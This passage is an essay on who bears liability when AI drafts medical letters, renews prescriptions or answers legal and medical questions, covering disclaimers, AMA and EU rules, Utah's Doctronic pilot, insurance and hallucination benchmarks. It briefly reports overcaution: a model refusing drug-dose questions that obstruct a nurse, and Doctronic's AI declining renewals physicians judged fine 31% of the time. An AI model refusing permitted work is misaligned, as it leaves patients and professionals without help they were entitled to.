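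A developer can also train the model to decline certain requests or run a separate filter that blocks them. These are the only restrictions that work on a user who hasn't read the policy. But a model usually can't verify who is asking. If it refuses to discuss the maximum dose of a drug, it may protect someone in danger but also obstruct a nurse who is checking a prescription. Referring the user to a professional is often better than refusing. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* tested several models, which almost always answered the most urgent medical questions with an explicit or urgent recommendation to seek professional care.

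### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can inform the reader better if it is specific. The NHS policy on Copilot requires staff to label its output with a notice that the content needs human review and may be "inaccurate, unreliable or offensive". The notice makes sense on draft minutes for a colleague, but on a letter to a patient it would amount to asking her to review the hospital's work. The woman in the invented case could have acted on a notice that said "This letter may leave out allergies, so please check that yours are listed".

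A disclaimer can also shift legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way of moving liability to users. A company can argue that it warned the user, who relied on the answer anyway. Such terms don't prevent lawsuits. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on one alleging that the chatbot violated California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

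Finally, a disclaimer can satisfy a statute. Under *California AB 3030* (2024), when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the notice goes at the beginning of an email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of an audio message. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains that messages about scheduling and billing are exempt, and that clinics risk fines and doctors risk disciplinary action if they don't comply.

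The law waives the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments made while the bill was pending. The exemption is reasonable in principle, since a patient gains little from a warning if a nurse has carefully corrected the text. But like the laws that reserve decisions for clinicians, it doesn't specify how careful the review must be. If the review is hurried, the patient gets neither a proper check nor a warning.

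California's law lets a hospital send a patient an unreviewed AI explanation of her biopsy, as long as the message includes the notice and instructions. Someone who wanted to keep AI to low-stakes tasks would not allow the message at all.

### Risk to the reader and the cost of restriction

Critics object that a disclaimer moves risk to the reader without reducing it. If an AI message wrongly tells a patient that her blood test is normal, the disclaimer doesn't make the message more accurate, and she can't repeat the test at home. Similarly, the judges' guidance acknowledges that people who represent themselves in court rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's legal information, but it tells judges to remind them that they are responsible for what they submit.

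Supporters can reply that the limit on tasks is meant to reduce the harm, and that the disclaimer only covers the small risk that remains. This is convincing for an appointment reminder, because a patient who doubts the date can ring the clinic. It isn't convincing for the biopsy message, or for a chatbot that answers any medical question above a warning that it can make mistakes. In those cases nobody has limited the task, and the reader bears a serious risk that she can do little about.

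Restricting AI to low-stakes tasks can also cause harm, which the calculation of expected harm leaves out. If a hospital stops using a model for discharge letters, doctors have to write them, and doctors often leave out essential information too. The hospital should therefore compare the harm from AI drafts with the harm from letters its doctors write themselves. If the AI drafts are better even when nobody checks them carefully, banning them would hurt more patients than it protected.

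## The case for placing responsibility on developers and institutions

A hospital could also keep the drafting tool and change who pays when a letter is wrong. On this view, the company that built the tool and the hospital that installed it should bear most of the liability. They can prevent a kind of error entirely, while a doctor with eleven letters to sign can at best catch one instance at a time.

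### The party best placed to prevent the harm

The principle behind this position comes from the economics of accident law. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued that courts should ask who was in the best position to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. Courts would not need to decide which precautions someone ought to have taken. The party in that position should pay whether or not it was careless, which gives it a reason to look for the cheapest precaution, including one that no judge would have thought of.

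Suppose again that one letter in 200 leaves out an allergy. If doctors spend four minutes comparing each letter with the allergy list and the drug chart, they spend more than 13 hours for each faulty letter they find. The vendor could instead write one program, for every hospital that uses the tool, that compares each draft with the allergy list and flags mismatches. The vendor also hears complaints from all its customers, whereas one doctor may never learn that the tool has this weakness. By Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the vendor should pay for the harm caused by most missing allergies.

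Under the same test, responsibility for other errors falls on different parties. If the hospital switched off the allergy check because it slowed down the record system, the hospital should be liable. If a doctor told a patient at the bedside to stop taking a tablet but never wrote it down, only the doctor could have caught the error when the draft continued the tablet.

Sorting errors in this way is harder after an accident, when the parties have lawyers. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* separates wrong output from poor integration into clinical work and from a clinician's failure to follow correct output, and also considers how much time and opportunity anyone had to catch the error. A single missing allergy could involve several of these factors, and each party would emphasise those that implicate someone else.

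Since 2019, the policy of the American Medical Association (AMA) has held that liability for AI should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and to avert or reduce the harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* reports that the association also wanted clear liability rules where the use of AI is mandatory. The AMA's autumn 2026 proposals build on both ideas.

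### The moral crumple zone

Blame for a failure often falls on someone other than the party best placed to prevent it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who is blamed when a highly automated system fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

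One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and accounts of the accident focused on their mistakes.

The junior doctor had no warning either, but she could have got better information than the operators could, by opening the chart. Elish's idea is a good warning about where blame tends to go, but it doesn't show that the person nearest the failure is innocent. That depends on what the person could reasonably have checked and how long it would have taken.

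Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025) describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to which doctors face a "no-win" situation because others expect them to rely on opaque tools and still hold them fully accountable for the outcome. The brief warns that the strain could contribute to burnout, which could in turn lead to more medical errors. The article also reports the view that physicians still bear the biggest legal risk, though hospitals face legal risk too if they fail to vet their tools, train staff and audit results.

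### Separate duties for doctors, developers and hospitals

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to prevent AI from harming patients when they do not control much of its development and deployment. According to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, the framework builds on earlier AMA guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI. In a toolkit for health systems, the AMA calls establishing accountability the "first and most essential step" in introducing such tools.

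For the discharge letter, dividing responsibility this way might require the vendor to measure how often drafts leave out allergies and to report the rate to its customers. The hospital would have to test the tool on its own records, train the doctors and give them time to check the drafts. The junior doctor would have to compare the draft with the allergy list. She would answer for skipping that comparison, but not for an error rate nobody had told her about.

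This is fairer to the doctor than a rule that holds only the signer responsible, but the letter could still be wrong even if everyone did their part. Suppose the vendor disclosed the error rate, the hospital trained its staff, and the doctor checked the allergy list, but the nurse had recorded the hives only in the nursing notes. If each party is liable only for neglecting its own duty, the woman in intensive care may get nothing. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, somebody would still have to pay. Both approaches treat control as important, but strict liability, unlike separate duties, doesn't depend on finding fault.

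### Indemnity clauses

The framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

Suppose the patient sues the hospital and the vendor, and a court awards her €600,000 and holds the vendor 70% responsible. The vendor owes her €420,000 and the hospital €180,000. But when the hospital bought the tool, it agreed to indemnify the vendor against any claim arising from clinical use of the drafts, so it has to reimburse the vendor and ends up paying the whole €600,000. The patient receives the same amount either way, but the vendor, which the court held mostly responsible, has little financial reason to fix the tool.

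A vendor can also promise to indemnify the hospital, but the promise may be worth less than it seems if the contract caps the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. If those fees were €80,000 and the patient sued only the hospital, the hospital would recover €80,000 from the vendor and bear the other €520,000.

Contracts can therefore undo much of how the law assigns liability. Medical Economics notes that they can shift it long before a case reaches court. NSO advises buyers to use the buyer's market to bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance on the developer's side and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use don't apply. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a psychiatrist in her own practice probably has to accept the standard ones. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) objects to such standard terms, arguing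 that "disclaim everything" was acceptable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It also suggests that investors ask vendors how they divide liability between the platform and the prescribing clinician.

Some indemnities in a vendor's favour are reasonable. If a hospital rewrites the instructions that the vendor tested, or uses a tool meant for discharge letters to choose drug doses, the hospital is best placed to prevent the errors that result. A clause limited to such changes would follow the principle, but the clause in the example covers every claim, whatever caused the error.

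### The November policy and the replies to it

Two weeks later, the AMA asked for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that institution to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

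The best argument for the shield is that physicians can't see some errors. The AMA gives the example of a system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. Experts who spoke to Bettelheim also worried about software that misjudges the urgency of a case without the attending doctor's knowledge. Holding a doctor liable for such an error wouldn't make her more careful, because she couldn't have done anything differently.

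The AMA represents physicians, and each of these proposals moves risk from them to other parties. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but those parties have their own interests and describe the problem differently.

Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how the systems perform, and point out that flaws are hard to identify because many systems are "black boxes". This argument is convincing for a small hospital with no data scientists, but less so for one that chose the tool, set the workload and could have compared 50 of its drafts with patients' charts before switching it on.

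The proposal on mandatory tools would affect hospitals most, but they could avoid much of it by calling the tool optional. The junior doctor has no real choice if she has half an hour for eleven letters and each takes 20 minutes by hand, even if the hospital lets her write them that way. A law that covered only written orders to use a tool would miss her case, so legislators would have to consider whether the hospital's staffing assumed that doctors would use it.

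AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices with generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation, but it also bears on liability, because a developer can hardly be the party best placed to know a tool's risks unless somebody monitors the tool after its release.

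Developers can also object that they don't control how people use their products. A vendor doesn't decide how many letters a doctor signs in an evening, and the company that trained the underlying model may not know that anyone uses it for discharge letters. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would protect developers from civil lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their product for a client, provided that they publish its specifications and known limitations. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output. Lummis and the AMA both want developers to disclose more, but Lummis sees disclosure as making the professional an informed user who can fairly bear the risk, while the AMA wants developers to bear the risk even after they disclose the limitations.

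A patient advocate could object to both shields, since each removes a defendant. If the law protects the doctor, the patient has to sue a software company, which is usually more difficult and expensive than showing that a doctor failed to open a chart. The company may also be protected. In an Alabama case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Federal authorisation of a device can sometimes block a lawsuit too. Medical Economics describes a 2024 case against the device maker Dexcom in which a Louisiana court considered whether one common type of authorisation does so. A shield for doctors would be much easier to defend if it applied only when the patient could recover from someone else. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer pays only if its customer is liable.

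### What European law asks

The European Union has gone further than the United States in placing duties on developers and institutions. Its AI Act regulates how they build and use AI systems, and its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products.

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, and systems for certain listed uses, such as emergency triage of patients or helping judges apply the law. Software that drafts discharge letters is covered only if it counts as such a device. A lawyer's use of a chatbot to draft a brief generally isn't high-risk.

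Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, roughly the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that gives a newly qualified doctor half an hour for eleven letters would find it hard to argue that she has the necessary support, but neither the Act nor the medical regulators specify how much time is enough.

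These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The fines don't go to the patient, and the Act doesn't give her a right to compensation. A separate directive would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but the European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

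The new Product Liability Directive is meant to provide compensation. It works through national laws and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, which was in dispute under the 1985 directive it replaces. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

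Bettelheim mentions that fault is difficult to prove inside an opaque model, and a defect could be just as hard to prove. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and a manufacturer that refuses must prove its product was not defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. A court could demand the wording of a model's instructions, which the vendor at the Dutch hospital kept secret, though the court would have to protect trade secrets.

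Under the directive, the manufacturer's liability to the patient also doesn't shrink when someone else contributed to the harm, so the vendor can't pay less by arguing that the doctor should have caught the omission. A contract can't limit that liability either. A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens the vendor's defence that it told users to check everything. But the directive doesn't forbid the hospital and the vendor to divide the cost between themselves, so the hospital in the earlier example might still have to reimburse the vendor.

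No language model is free of errors, so courts applying the directive will have to decide how many missing allergies make a drafting tool defective. The vendor might compare its drafts with doctors' own letters, many of which also lack essential information. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or private data. If a lawyer relies on a case that a chatbot invented and her client loses €50,000 as a result, the client can't use the directive to recover the money from the developer and would have to pursue the lawyer instead.

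### Whether protection would weaken the reason to check

The obvious objection to shielding doctors from lawsuits is that they would have less reason to check the patient's chart. The AMA's own statements give this objection some support. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policy meant to ensure that AI supports physicians' judgement rather than replaces it. At a discussion described in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". If physicians' judgement makes these tools safe to use, it seems odd to relieve physicians of liability when that judgement fails.

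Research on malpractice law, none of it about AI, suggests that a liability shield could have good or bad effects. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied US military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue over negligent care but their family members could. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less intensive inpatient care, with no measurable harm to their health. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that preventable harm in hospitals became more common after several states capped damages. The caps affected hospitals as well as doctors, so this finding is also a reason not to shield institutions.

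Shielding doctors from liability may weaken their checking of drafts more than it weakens most medical care. A surgeon who operates carelessly usually sees the result, but a doctor who signs a faulty letter may never hear what came of it six weeks later. Her conscience, her employer and the medical board would still give her reasons to check, but all of these depend on somebody discovering the error, and lawsuits are one way that happens.

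How much the AMA's proposal would protect doctors depends on the meaning of "as intended." If the vendor's instructions require a clinician to verify every statement against the full record, a doctor who misses anything has not used the tool as intended and has almost no protection. If they require only that a clinician review the draft, she might be protected after reading it in 20 seconds. The vendor usually writes these instructions, and it would have an incentive to make them as demanding as possible, because any doctor who fell short of them could be sued in its place.

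A better condition would specify a check that a doctor can complete in the time she has. For a discharge letter, a regulator or professional body could require her to compare the draft with the allergy list, the drug chart and the follow-up plan, and protect her if she did. She would then have a stronger reason to check, because four minutes' work would definitely protect her, whereas now she can't be sure that any amount of checking would satisfy a court. US anti-discrimination rules, which the AMA opposed when the government proposed them, already take a similar approach. They require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, but not to succeed.

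The weakness of such a list is that doctors may stop checking anything that isn't on it. The vendor would be liable for an error elsewhere in the letter, such as a missing scan result, and so would have a reason to prevent it. But until the vendor succeeded, patients would depend on doctors noticing errors they no longer had a legal reason to look for.

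## The case for letting AI act without a professional's check

Even a short list of required checks takes a doctor about four minutes per letter. Some people argue that certain tasks shouldn't require this check. If a system working alone makes fewer harmful errors than a doctor, or than a doctor who checks its work, then requiring the check slows care and may lead to deaths. They say accountability should come instead from testing the system before use, monitoring its results and requiring its operator to carry insurance.

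Experiments can measure whether a doctor's check improves the result, which depends on the task. The argument for letting AI act without that check is easier to make where no doctor is available, because requiring review would leave patients there with no service. Matthias's lung cancer system, for example, is for areas without a pathologist.

### What patients lose by waiting

Supporters have developed the argument furthest for repeat prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, whose company Doctronic renews prescriptions with AI, attributes about 30% of this nonadherence to difficulty getting the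 prescription. That share of the deaths would be 37,500 a year. But Pavelle's figure includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewal does little for them, so automation could probably save far fewer lives.

The Utah office also thinks critics hold the AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. In ordinary practice, a covering clinician may approve a queue of renewals without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records alone. The office concedes that this defence is incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember her, and missing information matters most in long-term illness, which most of these prescriptions treat.

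Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, says the resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many of the bills are based on the institute's template.

### How Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

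Utah's AI office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 12 months. The service opened in January 2026 at $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). It works in five steps:

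1. The patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI compares the label with a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
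4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI.
5. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, a Doctronic physician takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

The AI could initially renew about 190 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

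The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later made the first phase stricter by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 renewals before advancing. The change is sensible because 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets would show very little about blood thinners.

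### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension, and the consumer group Public Citizen supported them. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the trial was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That applies to the first phase, but the board was worried about what would happen once the AI authorised renewals by itself.

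The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. In May the state's AI office proposed that Doctronic ask everyone on certain blood thinners about bruising, black stools and planned operations, and have anyone who answers yes see a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the list.

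Smith's worry also applies to the information the AI can obtain. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood thinner after a bleed, but the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy database. If the patient is confused about her medicines and tells the AI that nothing has changed, it may renew the drug. A physician who reviews only what the AI collected would probably agree with the renewal. The hospital's discharge letter would reveal the problem if it mentioned the change. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or have the patient speak to a clinician, but preferred that the company recommend these steps and record why patients decline. It feared that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the trial was meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

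### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, about 22 of which would satisfy neither physician. It would also send about 87 patients to a physician unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some of the 87 patients a consultation, but unless the AI also got better at telling the cases apart, it would probably also increase the number of renewals that satisfied neither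 physician.

It is unclear how high the rate of agreement needs to be. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines in a separate trial, to reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would miss the 98% target even if a second physician's approval counted as agreement. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has begun an independent review.

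Agreement rates are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, records no serious safety incidents, which is reassuring only about fairly common harms. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses. The office's only evidence of benefit was anecdotes about convenience and more thorough medical histories.

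Seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so these results don't show how the AI performs when nobody checks it first. Utah has nevertheless approved more trials. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. One newer trial lets Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, though two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor, considers most of Doctronic's medicines low-risk. But she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned.

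### Who answers for a renewal

In Utah's trials, every prescription renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the state's AI office describes as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if she has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A patient can still sue her, but she is much less exposed to professional discipline than the junior doctor who signs a discharge letter.

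This is arguably fairer than disciplining someone for renewals she never saw. It also means that Doctronic has to bear most of the responsibility. For the first months of the trial, the company's terms of use stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the limit to renewals. The office now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

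Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Under Utah's current rules, a company must either buy insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself by paying claims from its own funds. Self-insurance may be adequate for a large hospital group, but a patient with a serious injury could get very little from a start-up that runs out of money.

### Devices whose makers accept liability

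In 2018, before the language models in Utah existed, the FDA authorised an autonomous diagnostic device, now called LumineticsCore, that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the device's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In its 2019 policy on AI, the AMA asked every developer of autonomous clinical systems to do the same.

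*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the device on 900 people with diabetes in primary care practices before the FDA authorised it. The device detected 87% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy, missing about one in eight patients who needed a referral, and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. But a family doctor usually can't grade retinal photographs, so requiring her to approve each result would add no expertise.

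The device's job is also much narrower than Doctronic's. It answers one question from photographs, and specialists can establish the right answer for each patient in a trial, so its maker can estimate how many mistakes it will have to pay for. Doctronic's AI covers about 190 medicines and depends on what patients remember and choose to mention. When Utah's trial began, the main published evidence for the AI came from company scientists, who found that its diagnoses matched doctors' in about 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for doctors.

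The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought its permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate.

### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

A health service can also reduce human review without eliminating it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women that compared this practice with a system in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the AI system, one radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

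Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the system cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, equivalent to going from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112.

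This trial is the best evidence that more human review isn't always better. Requiring two people to read every scan would have taken far more of the radiologists' time and found a smaller share of the cancers. But a radiologist still read every scan, so it would take another trial to show what would happen if the AI cleared the lowest-scoring women on its own. This trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks, which may have helped radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise have missed.

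The Swedish method is hard to apply to prescriptions or discharge letters. It works because the AI can pick out the scans most likely to contain cancer, whereas a letter that omits an allergy is usually not flagged.

### Licences and the dispute over agents

In November 2026 the AMA, which wants to distinguish AI tools that support care from the practice of medicine, adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, had objected to the Utah trial, telling Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

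Meier could fairly reply that physicians have a financial interest in keeping this work for themselves, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. A medical licence certifies that someone has shown competence across a broad field, and it gives a board a person to question, retrain or suspend. An AI that renews 190 medicines hasn't shown such broad competence, and questioning it would produce only more generated text. But the objection is much weaker against Utah's permit, which allows one company to perform one task. The state can cancel the permit at any time, and the company's executives can answer questions. In its own 2019 position on autonomous systems, the AMA also assumed that a machine could make some diagnoses if its developer took responsibility.

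Hospitals are considering AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often run on a model from another company. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control these agents and be responsible for them. At present it is usually the hospital. Hospitals particularly fear that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

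Doctronic partly avoids this dispute because it built and operates its own system, so a patient knows whom to sue. If a hospital used an outside company's agent to send discharge letters, the woman in the invented case might find that the hospital didn't control the agent and the developer had never agreed to answer for it. Anderson sees Doctronic's insurance as a sign that technology companies may begin to accept a share of liability.

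### What insurance can replace

An insured operator could compensate the woman in intensive care at least as well as an insured doctor, if the policy covers what happened. Many existing policies don't. Medical Protection, which protects doctors against claims, excludes fully autonomous AI in its *New policy* (2025) and requires a human to make the final decision. An insurance executive quoted by Insurance News describes how every insurer could decline the same claim: the hospital's malpractice insurer because no clinician made the decision, the cyber insurer because nobody broke into the network, and the vendor's insurer because its policy excludes bodily injury. His company is developing a product to fill this gap, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but the exclusions he describes are plausible.

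Dedicated insurance for AI errors is now available. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes a policy that covers legal fees and compensation when a chatbot's mistakes harm customers. But it pays only if the chatbot performs far below expectations, and a system that has always left out one allergy in 200 might be performing as expected.

Insurance can also make an operator more careful. If a company charges $4 per renewal and a serious injury costs $500,000 to compensate, one such claim in every 125,000 renewals would use up all its fees. An insurer with good data would charge more for a dangerous medicine or refuse to cover it, which would give the company a strong reason to take it off the list. But insurers have little data so far, and Mello notes that courts have hardly begun to decide such cases. Premiums also reflect only the harm that people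 claim for, and a patient who has a stroke after an inappropriate renewal may never connect the two.

Many claims may also arrive at once, because a faulty update could affect everyone whose prescription the AI renews that week, while a tired doctor's mistake usually harms one patient. An insurer can protect itself by limiting the total it will pay, but that leaves some injured patients with less compensation.

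A patient who receives an insurance payout still doesn't know why her letter left out the hives. The insurer may advise the operator to say as little as possible while a claim is open. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point in its system, and a similar log could show whether the allergy ever reached the model. Somebody would still have to read the log, explain it to her and apologise. An operator could employ a person to do this, but the law would have to impose that duty separately from the duty to carry insurance.

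Discipline is harder to replace. A hospital can counsel the junior doctor, supervise her for a month and let her continue. A state can withdraw an operator's permit, but it may hesitate to do so over one injury if thousands of patients rely on the service. Utah has a more measured option in its trials of AI that diagnoses and treats patients. There, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns every case to a physician for review. The operator therefore needs enough physicians to take over at short notice, even if it rarely uses them otherwise.

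## Whether professionals catch the model's errors

A physician who reviews a model's work helps the patient only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. That depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors she notices, and how often she changes something that was right.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often the models guess when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the company has since dropped the ones that had become too easy. A model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered partially or did not answer.

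In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These guessing rates are easy to confuse with error rates, but they measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, rather than of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, so it guesses on more than half of those it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers only about 5% wrongly, but just 58% correctly. A lawyer with a good database might prefer Carbon, because she knows what to look up when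 it declines to answer.

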